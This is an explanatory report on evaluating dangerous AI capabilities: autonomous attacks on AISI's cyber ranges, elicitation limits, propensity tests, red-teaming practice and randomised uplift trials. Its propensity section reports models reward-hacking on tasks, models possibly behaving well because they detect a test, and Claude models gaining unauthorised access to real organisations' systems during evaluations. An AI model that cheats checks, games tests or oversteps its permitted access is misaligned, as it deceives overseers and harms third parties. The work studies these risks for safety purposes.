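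Saturation is a serious problem for tracking progress. It matters less when testing whether a model has reached a particular level, because a perfect score is enough to show that it has. Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench doesn't show the limit of what the model can do, or prove that it can exploit any flaw.

The fall from 100% to 39% is also relevant to the objection that models may have seen the answers in training. People publish explanations of known vulnerabilities, often with working code, and developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a model that appears to work out an attack may be recalling one. Recent vulnerabilities are less likely to be in the training data, so a model that had memorised some of the older answers would be expected to score lower on the recent ones. But the recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, and the two scores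 alone can't separate these explanations. To do that, an evaluator would need to test the model on old and new vulnerabilities of similar difficulty.

The Forum recommends checking that training data does not contain the test. Using material that did not exist when the developer trained the model is a stronger protection, but a model with internet access may still find the answers during the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Memorised answers are less of a problem in a safety test than in a school exam, because a criminal can use a working attack that the model recalls. However, they are weak evidence that the model could attack a target nobody has written about.

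The objection that has most changed AISI's own tests is that the tasks may miss the skill that matters. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes how the institute started with public "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the contestant exploits a flaw to retrieve hidden text. These were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring. An intruder in a real network has to work out where things are, combine several small weaknesses and recover when something fails.

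AISI uses cyber ranges to address this problem. They resemble what the Forum calls threat simulation assessments, which simulate a large part of a threat scenario from end to end. With such a simulation, evaluators don't have to guess which single skill is holding attackers back. But ranges are expensive to build, so an institute will only ever have a few, and a few invented networks can represent only a small part of the variety in real ones.

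### Why testers aim for the upper bound

An ordinary user's experience is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a model. Attackers can keep experimenting for months after release, share good prompts and write better scaffolds. The Forum's taxonomy therefore includes the maximal capability evaluation, which aims to find the upper bound of a model's ability so that the developer can plan for the worst case.

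The test can only approach that bound from below. Suppose *S*(*m*, *e*) is the true success rate of model *m* under elicitation *e*. The evaluator wants the maximum of *S*(*m*, *e*) over every elicitation that a relevant attacker could manage, but has time to try only a few. The best true rate among those few cannot be higher than the maximum and may be well below it. Measured scores are also noisy, so an evaluator who tries ten scaffolds and reports the highest score will tend to pick one whose score was raised by chance, and so overstate what that scaffold can do.

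A score therefore describes a model together with its elicitation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* makes this explicit by reporting "best-harness success rates", the rates from whichever scaffold performed best. This method suits a search for the upper bound of a model's capability, but it fits less well with the Forum's advice to apply the same prompting techniques to all the models in a comparison, because the scaffold that works best for one model may hold another back. An evaluator who wants both a maximum and a fair comparison may have to run two sets of tests.

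AISI's work on Mythos Preview is a recent case in which elicitation measurably changed the result. The model's performance on the ranges, which are simulated networks, kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. The model and the networks stayed the same, so anyone who had set a lower token limit would have reported worse performance. This is better evidence that elicitation affects results than the small shifts in Anthropic's virology scores after it allowed longer reasoning.

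### The December 2026 cyber range result

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have their own system for controlling accounts and access. The protections include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and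 security software on individual machines.

Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. This hash would give an attacker control of the Windows systems there. The models received no help beyond this objective.

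| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

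Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of a high success rate under these conditions. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all twelve less than 5% of the time. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the result, because the network was new, AISI had not planted a solution that could have leaked, and it ran the tests with the internet off.

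These figures again show how much a score depends on elicitation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so about half of its runs needed at least that many. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million tokens, it would have recorded roughly six successes at most, a success rate of half or less, unless the model had used fewer tokens under the tighter limit.

Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Success rates can't separate the two Astra models, but time and cost can. The newer model took a little over a third as long as the older one and cost about 40% as much.

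The field moved quickly. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol later achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the harder range.

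Sol failed to solve Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports AISI's remark that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol was still capable of harm, since each FrontierCyber challenge it solved for Irregular involved successfully compromising, under controlled conditions, a system currently in common use.

AISI's test shows that the two Astra models can take over a small, hardened, unmonitored network at modest cost when their safeguards are off and they start with a foothold inside it. They did this without human guidance or a prepared attack route to find. AISI considers this support for OpenAI's Critical rating because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

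AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs don't show what attacks a member of the public could carry out with the released products. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards.

The network also had no security team, human or AI, watching for intruders, although automated protection was running. The median run lasted 15 hours and involved many experiments on unfamiliar systems. An alert team might have many chances to notice a run like that, but it might pass unnoticed at a company that seldom checks its logs. The test doesn't show which is more likely.

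A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI had intended. The range's router was misconfigured, so the models could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began from a position of "assumed compromise", as if an intruder had already got in. The next version of the range will separately test starting from outside and inside the network.

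Help Net Security lists smaller differences between the simulation and a real network. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. The network also had no cloud services, real users or clutter from old systems. The lack of users and services may have made the attack harder by leaving fewer ways in, though it also left the attacker less to search through.

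AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could improve them. The results are a minimum for the models' ability in this environment, but not in a harder one. Because the setup error let the models bypass the outer machines, the runs don't establish any minimum ability to break in from outside. Mathur quotes AISI in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* as saying that a real attacker would still need to gain initial access and to avoid or outpace any defenders.

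Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Both can be true because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one, a point Haigh also made, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

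The test has no human baseline, which would require skilled attackers to attempt the same network. Some press coverage compared the five months AISI spent building the range with the five hours of the fastest run, but as Thesis9 points out, this compares making a test with passing it. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which would take an uplift study.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

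AISI told the model to attack in every run on Zero Energy, so the results measure its ability to attack and don't show whether it would attack anything unprompted. A propensity test addresses that question by putting a model in a situation where it can misbehave and observing what it chooses to do.

GPT-6.2 Astra has results of both kinds. The startup Gray Swan built a benchmark of 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents reward hack, meaning they pass a check without properly doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, the lowest of any model tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1%. A model that can take over a hardened network could presumably also tamper with a poorly guarded test, so GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate looks more like a tendency not to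 cheat than an inability to.

The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because breaking into a network and cheating on a task are different skills. An evaluator could make it exact by running each scenario twice, first with an instruction to cheat and then without one. The first run would measure capability and the second propensity. Because both runs use the same task, its difficulty could not explain any difference between the results.

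A more capable model can also have a lower propensity to misbehave. GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found it was also better at respecting security boundaries and staying within what it was permitted to do. Inferring propensity from capability would have wrongly suggested that Astra was more likely to overstep those limits.

Good behaviour also doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A well-behaved model may still follow a harmful instruction, and someone who stole its weights could retrain it. It may also behave well because it detects signs of a test. A weak model with bad tendencies can look safe because its attempts at harm fail. A more capable successor with the same tendencies would then do harm that nobody had predicted from earlier results.

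Low rates matter too when a model acts often. Gray Swan argues that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, so the rate to aim for is very close to zero. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% held in ordinary work, and each opportunity was independent, the model would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

Successful misbehaviour is evidence of both capability and propensity, although the evidence about propensity can be hard to interpret. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were plainly capable of doing this. But the evaluators had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Their actions are therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to attack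 real organisations than they would be if the models had been told the truth.

None of the four tests was meant to produce an incident of this kind. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth only after it discovered a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The original evaluation scores would have recorded whether Claude completed its task, but not whose computers it had used.

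## Red-teaming: two practices under one name

A capability test starts from a task and a scoring rule. Red-teaming is more open-ended, with people or programs searching for flaws, harmful outputs or dangerous uses and choosing each attempt based on the last. The model is usually the target in red-teaming, whereas it was the attacker in AISI's cyber ranges. But developers also use "red-teaming" to describe having an expert work with a cooperative model to assess its knowledge.

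### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for their opponents. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using independent teams that played the attacker against classified systems.

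In computer security the term now has a fairly exact meaning. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an authorised group that emulates a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work in real operating conditions. According to a second entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the defenders, or blue team, typically have to hold out over a significant period in a realistic setting, with a neutral "white team" as referee.

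AI specialists borrowed the term before chatbots were popular. In October 2020 Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and 11 partners published a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that drew partly on the work of AI red teams, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Many more people heard the term in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a red-teaming contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands signed up to test eight language models. CSET describes challenges such as getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number.

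A contest like this has little in common with an attack on an enterprise. Its target is a model rather than an organisation. CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop it held in December 2024, observes that most exercises test one model in isolation, although many of the harms people worry about depend on the larger system around it. Participants often don't imitate a particular adversary either, for example when they coax a chatbot into bad arithmetic. There may also be no live defence. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, found that most exercises had four steps: gather some critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the results. None of these steps involves a defender responding to the attack.

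The research literature shows a similar split. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported planning the engagement, scanning the target or analysing its vulnerabilities, which are all common stages of a cyber exercise. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Some AI teams may have done preparatory work and left it out of their papers, so the two practices could differ less than the review suggests.

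Sinha and colleagues call adversary emulation "the defining feature" of red-teaming and want the two professions to merge. Their opponents think AI differs so much from other software that cybersecurity's rules would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care which part of a system is AI and will attack whichever part is weakest. Their reply seems right for a company's customer-service agent, which is surrounded by ordinary software. It is less persuasive for a question like whether a chatbot gives racist answers, where there may be no attacker.

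Majumdar and colleagues also appeal to the original meaning of red-teaming, but they take it to be an exercise in critical thinking, in which a group challenges the assumptions behind a plan, rather than an attack. They complain that security specialists have turned it into a search for ways to break things. Their version would begin before anyone had built a model, by asking whether the problem needed AI at all. So appealing to the original meaning does not settle what an AI red team should do.

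### The 2023 American definition

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, this testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and is most often done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods.

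These words mattered legally because developers of the most powerful models, provisionally those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, had to report red-teaming results to the federal government. NIST was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on certain subjects, including whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, could discover and exploit software flaws, or might replicate itself. Under that interim wording, a company that had not run such tests would have had no results from them to report.

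President Donald Trump revoked the order, and with it the reporting duty, on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His June 2026 order relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause under which the testing framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

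The definition is still in use, however. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* repeats the order's first sentence but omits the second, so it doesn't mention adversarial methods. The Frontier Model Forum quotes the first sentence in its taxonomy, but changes "system" to "model or system" and gives the wrong number for the order. Majumdar and colleagues use nearly the same words as a working definition without mentioning the order. A reader could find the definition in a government glossary, an industry brief and a critical research paper without realising that it had one origin.

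The phrase does little to distinguish red-teaming from other testing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the order did not require adversarial methods, and that its definition arguably covered penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), bug bounties and automated scanning. A weekly check of a chatbot for racial bias, using a fixed list of questions, is also a structured effort to find flaws. So, arguably, is a randomised trial of whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, because the order includes potential risks from misuse among the things a red team looks for. The words "often" and "most often" in the definition describe typical cases and exclude nothing. The definition leaves out little except accidental discovery, such as a user stumbling on a bad answer, and testing that isn't meant to find flaws.

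Another US agency defines red-teaming differently. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Spring and Bawa define it as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". Taken literally, this excludes a developer's own red team, however aggressive, but includes a multiple-choice test run by an outside firm.

### Attacking the safeguards and questioning the model

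None of these definitions mentions the setting that matters most to a reader of safety reports, which is whether the model's safeguards were on.

In safeguard testing, testers take the model or product with its trained refusals and filters in place and try to get help that it is supposed to withhold. If they succeed, the safeguards have failed. In expert probing, the developer gives a helpful-only model, or something close to one, to an expert such as a virologist. The expert doesn't need to trick the model, and instead asks what a malicious person would want to know, follows up on vague answers, and judges whether the advice is correct and complete enough to use. The three chemists who rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 were doing something similar.

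The Forum's description of red-teaming covers both practices, since it includes bringing out a model's harmful capabilities and measuring the risk that remains. Participants at CSET's workshop ran into the same ambiguity, and CSET reports that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Biden's order combined the two practices in a single clause. It covered whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons, which is a question about ability, and what the company had done to improve its red-team results, which is mostly a question about protection.

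Suppose a model with its refusals removed can correctly answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions, and its safeguards stop all but one request in twenty. Someone who put each question once to the finished product would get about four correct answers. They would also get four from a second model that has no safeguards but knows only four of the answers. The two products look equally safe, but someone who stole the first model's weights or found a reliable way past its filter could get 80 answers from it, while the second model could give them no more than four unless they taught it more.

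"Red-teaming found little" can therefore mean at least two things. If the safeguards were on, they may have withstood these testers for the length of the test, or the model may have had little harmful information to provide. If the refusals were off, the model probably has little such information, which would be reassuring even if every filter later failed. That conclusion depends on the experts having drawn out what the model could provide, and they may have asked poor questions, lacked the right tools or met some leftover refusals. Their result also doesn't show how well the safeguards work, because nobody was testing them.

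The two practices also call for different responses to bad results. When experts find that a model contains a great deal of knowledge, the developer has a reason to build stronger safeguards or delay the release. When testers get past the safeguards, the developer needs to fix the weakness but may not be able to. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix, whereas a small code change can often fix an ordinary software bug. They recommend treating such a weakness as a class with many instances. If a developer blocks only the wording a tester used, a second team might quickly find another that works.

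CSET sensibly suggests that when an exercise is meant to test a model's guardrails, perhaps testers should always attack an unguarded version too and compare the results. In the example above, this would have produced figures of 80 and four for the first model, and four and four for the second. CSET also proposes measuring how much testers have to alter a prompt to get past the guardrails on different versions of a model. This could show whether a new version is harder to attack, even if testers eventually succeed against every version.

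Neither practice can rule out what the testers failed to find, and the same is true of capability tests. CSET observes that people nonetheless hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise about the outcome.

### Testers, time and records

The weight a null result deserves depends on how the exercise was set up. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared what organisations called red-teaming in the early years of chatbots. They examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the DEF CON contest. They also surveyed 104 research papers and read the public comments that NIST received about its work under the executive order. The models are long obsolete and the case studies rely on what companies chose to disclose, but anyone planning an exercise today faces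 the same choices.

The first choice is who does the testing. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the testers were handpicked experts, crowds recruited online or at an event, or language models set to attack other models. The choice largely determined how much time and access testers had. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and used the model through an ordinary interface. Two of the other exercises lasted six or seven months before release, and experts sometimes received versions without safety guardrails. The term "red-teaming" could therefore cover both safeguard testing and expert probing. Bing Chat's testers used it for some early work that was mainly open-ended experimentation to learn what the underlying model could do.

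Short time limits also narrowed what some testers looked for. They kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that took more effort may have gone untested. A narrower goal would reduce this problem, but testers told to look for biological risks are unlikely to report a privacy leak. Most of the exercises had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that a varied group would look for different kinds of harm.

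Planners also need a stopping rule. A team can stop when its time runs out, after a set number of attempts, at the first success, or when it no longer finds anything new. Stopping at the first success shows that a flaw exists but not how common it is. If a team finds nothing in 40 hours, readers can at least compare that figure with how long a real attacker might keep trying. Having no rule is the worst option, because the developer can then end the exercise when the results look good. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for planners includes whether the exercise has a time limit, what would count as success and how much risk is acceptable.

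The last choice is what to record and publish. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and the testers released their full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, in only one. Developers have a fair reason to withhold some of this, since people could use a list of successful attacks to cause harm. That reason hardly applies to costs, yet none of the six gave a complete figure. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much effort went into an exercise or what a comparable one would require.

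All six exercises found problematic behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a conflict of interest may keep a company's own testers from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it. They concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theater". That is a fair criticism of some of the public claims. But developers did propose or make changes in response to the problems the exercises found, although the public often had no way to check whether the changes worked.

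Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful, as they do with hate speech. Another 19 dealt with consentive risks, such as leaks of private data, which almost everyone would reject. The rest covered both or neither. Feffer and colleagues think researchers have put too much effort into the disputed cases. They include the stock question of how to build a bomb among these, because related information is available on Wikipedia. They explain that testers keep asking it because developers say their models should refuse, so an answer shows that the safeguards are brittle, whether or not it would help anyone build a bomb. The question is therefore reasonable for testing safeguards but a poor measure of dangerous knowledge.

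An automated red-teaming program can make thousands of attempts and repeat them on the next version of a model, which no group of experts could do. But it can count only the harms that its scoring method can detect. In the cases Feffer and colleagues studied, the automated judges had been trained on existing collections of offensive dialogue, so they covered only certain kinds of bad reply. Expert probing is even harder to score automatically, because the program would have to distinguish a procedure that works from one that only looks plausible.

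A bug bounty, in which a developer pays outsiders for the flaws they report, opens the search to people the developer would not have thought to hire. It suits safeguard testing because participants can work on the product that the public uses. Its weakness is that participants report their successes but not their failed attempts, so a lack of reports could mean that the safeguards are strong or that few people tried. Outsiders may also face legal risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned after the 2023 order that US protections for good-faith security research might not cover people who get around a chatbot's guardrails.

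### How practitioners understand the work

Interviews published since then show that practitioners still mean different things by the term. In *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described red-teaming as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager described it as testing in advance to prevent an AI from producing harmful content.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies the people who write the attacks. Many exercises rely on red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers searched public repositories for such datasets, invited 76 people who had worked with them, and interviewed the 22 who accepted. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

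Twenty of the 22 participants saw red-teaming as a search through a practically endless set of possible prompts for ones that work, so they cared about attack success rates and how much of the set they had covered. The other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content, and scored their results against labels fixed in advance. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, with one prompt and one answer. Several participants nonetheless thought that a model might refuse a blunt request but give way over a longer conversation, a failure most of their own tests would miss.

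Participants who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm without questioning it. One, however, removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used set because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright. Others struggled to judge individual answers. One researcher was unsure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Readers cannot see these choices in the final score, which gives only the share of attacks that succeeded.

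A model may comply with a request for bomb-making instructions and then produce nonsense. Participants were unsure whether to score this as a successful attack because the model had engaged with the request, or to count only accurate and usable instructions. Both rules are defensible, since the first measures whether the safeguards held and the second measures how much dangerous help got through. But only someone with the relevant expertise can apply the second rule, as one participant remarked about instructions for making poison gas, and none of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computing on red-teaming.

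The 20-to-2 split describes the people who build public datasets, and expert probing inside companies could look quite different. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students and only three came from industry. The researchers recruited through public datasets, so they were unlikely to reach the biologists and chemists who question unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. Still, other teams reuse these datasets, so a student's decision about what counts as harmful can end up in many later evaluations.

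### Whether a law should rely on the word

The loose usage matters most when red-teaming is required. In its article on the DEF CON contest, CSET argued that treating "red-teaming" as a synonym for AI testing, without an agreed definition, would leave any testing requirement "wide open for interpretation". Suppose a law said only that developers must red-team their models. A company could comply by having outside specialists attack the finished product for six months, or by paying crowdworkers to spend an afternoon trying to make the chatbot swear. A regulator who thought the second effort inadequate could not cite anything in the law to show that it was.

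Besides asking for a narrower term, CSET objected to equating red-teaming with clever prompts, since this ignores AI systems that don't take written instructions, as well as attacks such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data. It wanted a shared definition that covered both safety and security, and wanted lawmakers to treat red-teaming as one of several phases of testing. Companies had practical reasons to agree, and Feffer and colleagues found that even firms experienced in red-teaming asked NIST for more concrete guidance.

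There is a case for defining red-teaming loosely. Feffer and colleagues allow that it may be a valuable "big-tent idea" that brings together people who study very different harms. CSET notes that some red-teamers reject the requirement for adversarial methods because the practice now covers safety as well as security. They have a point, because a team that only imitated criminals might never discover that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to honest patients. The Forum values red-teaming partly for discovering risks that nobody has thought of, and a strict definition could discourage such exploration. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticised the 2023 order's broad definition but welcomed the official recognition that discriminatory or erroneous outputs deserve testing too.

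These are good reasons for a research community or a company to use the word freely, but weaker reasons for putting it in a law without further detail. The definition in Biden's order was not meant to be sufficient by itself, since NIST's guidance was supposed to supply the detail. European legislators similarly left the details of adversarial testing to the Code of Practice. A regulator can use a vague word if a companion document specifies which version of the model to test, which safeguards should be on, who should test it, for how long, and what record they should keep.

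## Uplift studies: comparing people with and without AI

Red-teamers can show that a model will explain a dangerous procedure, but they usually can't show whether the explanation helps anyone more than a search engine would. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues criticize this in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), writing that most red-teaming exercises end once harmful content appears and that few measure what a motivated person could do with conventional tools. Uplift studies are meant to fill that gap by measuring how much more people can do with a model than with whatever they would otherwise use.

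### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose each participant scores 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing, so that a group's average outcome is its success rate. Researchers can then express uplift in two ways:

- difference = average outcome with AI − average outcome without AI
- ratio = average outcome with AI ÷ average outcome without AI

A difference below zero, or a ratio below 1, means that the AI made people worse at the task.

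The difference between two groups' success rates can give a very different impression from the ratio. In an invented trial, 2 of 200 people (1%) succeed at a hard task using only web search, and 10 of another 200 (5%) succeed using web search and an AI model. The difference is a modest 4 percentage points, but the ratio is 5. On an easier task, success rates of 60% and 80% would give a difference of 20 points and a ratio of only 1.33.

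The difference in success rates is useful for estimating how many extra successes the AI would produce. If 1,000 such people tried each task, the AI would add about 40 successes on the hard one and 200 on the easy one. The ratio is useful when nobody knows how many people will try, as with attackers, but it doesn't show whether the starting rate was one in a hundred or one in a million.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which Anthropic has also used, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. Ratios work for success rates but not for many grading scales. If experts mark plans from 0 to 4, an improvement from 1 to 2 doubles the score. If the same scale were numbered from 1 to 5, the same improvement would be from 2 to 3, a ratio of 1.5.

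The ratio also can't be calculated when nobody in the control group succeeds, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if the task is impossible without AI, but a small control group can't establish that. If the true success rate without AI were 5%, everyone in a control group of 20 would fail about 36% of the time, and one success in the AI group would then raise the flag.

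They also recommend a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. Without it, a researcher can't tell whether people and AI achieved something together or the participants just passed on the model's answer. This condition is easy to add for work on a computer, but harder in a physical laboratory, where a person or machine has to handle the equipment.

### A randomised uplift trial, step by step

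Uplift studies have to compare different people, because no one can attempt the same task for the first time both with and without AI. If participants chose whether to use AI, the more skilled or determined ones might choose it more often, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the AI from those advantages. A randomised uplift trial avoids this by assigning people to groups by chance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial in unusual detail. The trial tested whether AI helped beginners with laboratory skills of the kind needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

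The researchers advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and 153 people took part. They registered their main measure of success before the work began, which makes it hard to switch to a more flattering one later. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, including those who would then work without it.

An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, using random numbers from a public service run by NIST so that others could check for tampering. Random assignment means that any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

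The researchers also had to decide which tools each group could use. The control group worked on laptops supplied by the study, with access to search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and filters blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding AI to internet access, not of replacing internet access with AI.

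Both groups had the same five tasks and the same time, 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks. The instructions stated only the goals, so participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The time limit affects the result, because someone who would have succeeded in week nine counts as a failure. Model cards often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, according to one of the 16 people with experience of uplift studies whom Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

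The graders did not know who had used AI. Participants worked under code names, and two coordinators who had no part in the grading collected the samples and mixed those from both groups. The researchers lowered the success threshold for one task after the sessions had ended, but they did not yet know which results belonged to which group, so they could not choose a threshold to favour either.

Participants can't be blinded in the same way, because they know whether they are using a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two ways this could distort results. Control participants may become discouraged, which exaggerates the benefit of AI, or work harder to prove themselves, which hides it. The AI group may also do better because they expect to. Paskov and colleagues observe that whether this expectation effect is an error depends on the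 purpose of the trial, because people outside the laboratory have expectations of AI too.

The last step is to estimate the effect and its uncertainty. In the invented trial with 2 and 10 successes, the usual approximation, which is rough with so few successes, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points for the difference and about 1.1 to 22 for the ratio. The data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in the success rate to a twentyfold one. Hong and colleagues' trial had the same problem because few people in either group completed the core tasks.

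Researchers disagree about how strong evidence must be to count as a finding. The guidelines propose a strict standard for new claims about AI's effects, accepting only results that would arise less than 0.5% of the time if AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the conventional 5%, because they consider overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe worse than raising a false alarm. The stricter standard is reasonable for a scientist adding to a body of knowledge, who should worry about false positives, and the looser one for a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, for whom missing a real effect is the greater danger.

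### Being offered AI and using it

People who are given an AI model may not use it. In Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. Researchers therefore distinguish the effect of being offered AI from the effect of using it.

The effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to the AI group and everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they used the model. Suppose 16% of the AI group and 10% of the control group succeed, so the effect of the offer is 6 percentage points, but only 60% of the AI group ever open the model. If the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it, the whole effect comes from the 60% who open the model, and the effect on them is 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 percentage points.

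More generally, statisticians divide the effect of the offer by the gap in usage between the groups. If 10% of the control group had also found a way to use AI, the gap would be 50 points and the estimated effect of use would be 12 points. This estimate is called the complier average causal effect because it applies to "compliers", people who use AI when a study offers it and otherwise don't. The calculation assumes that the assignment affects results only through use of the AI, and that nobody does the opposite of what they are told.

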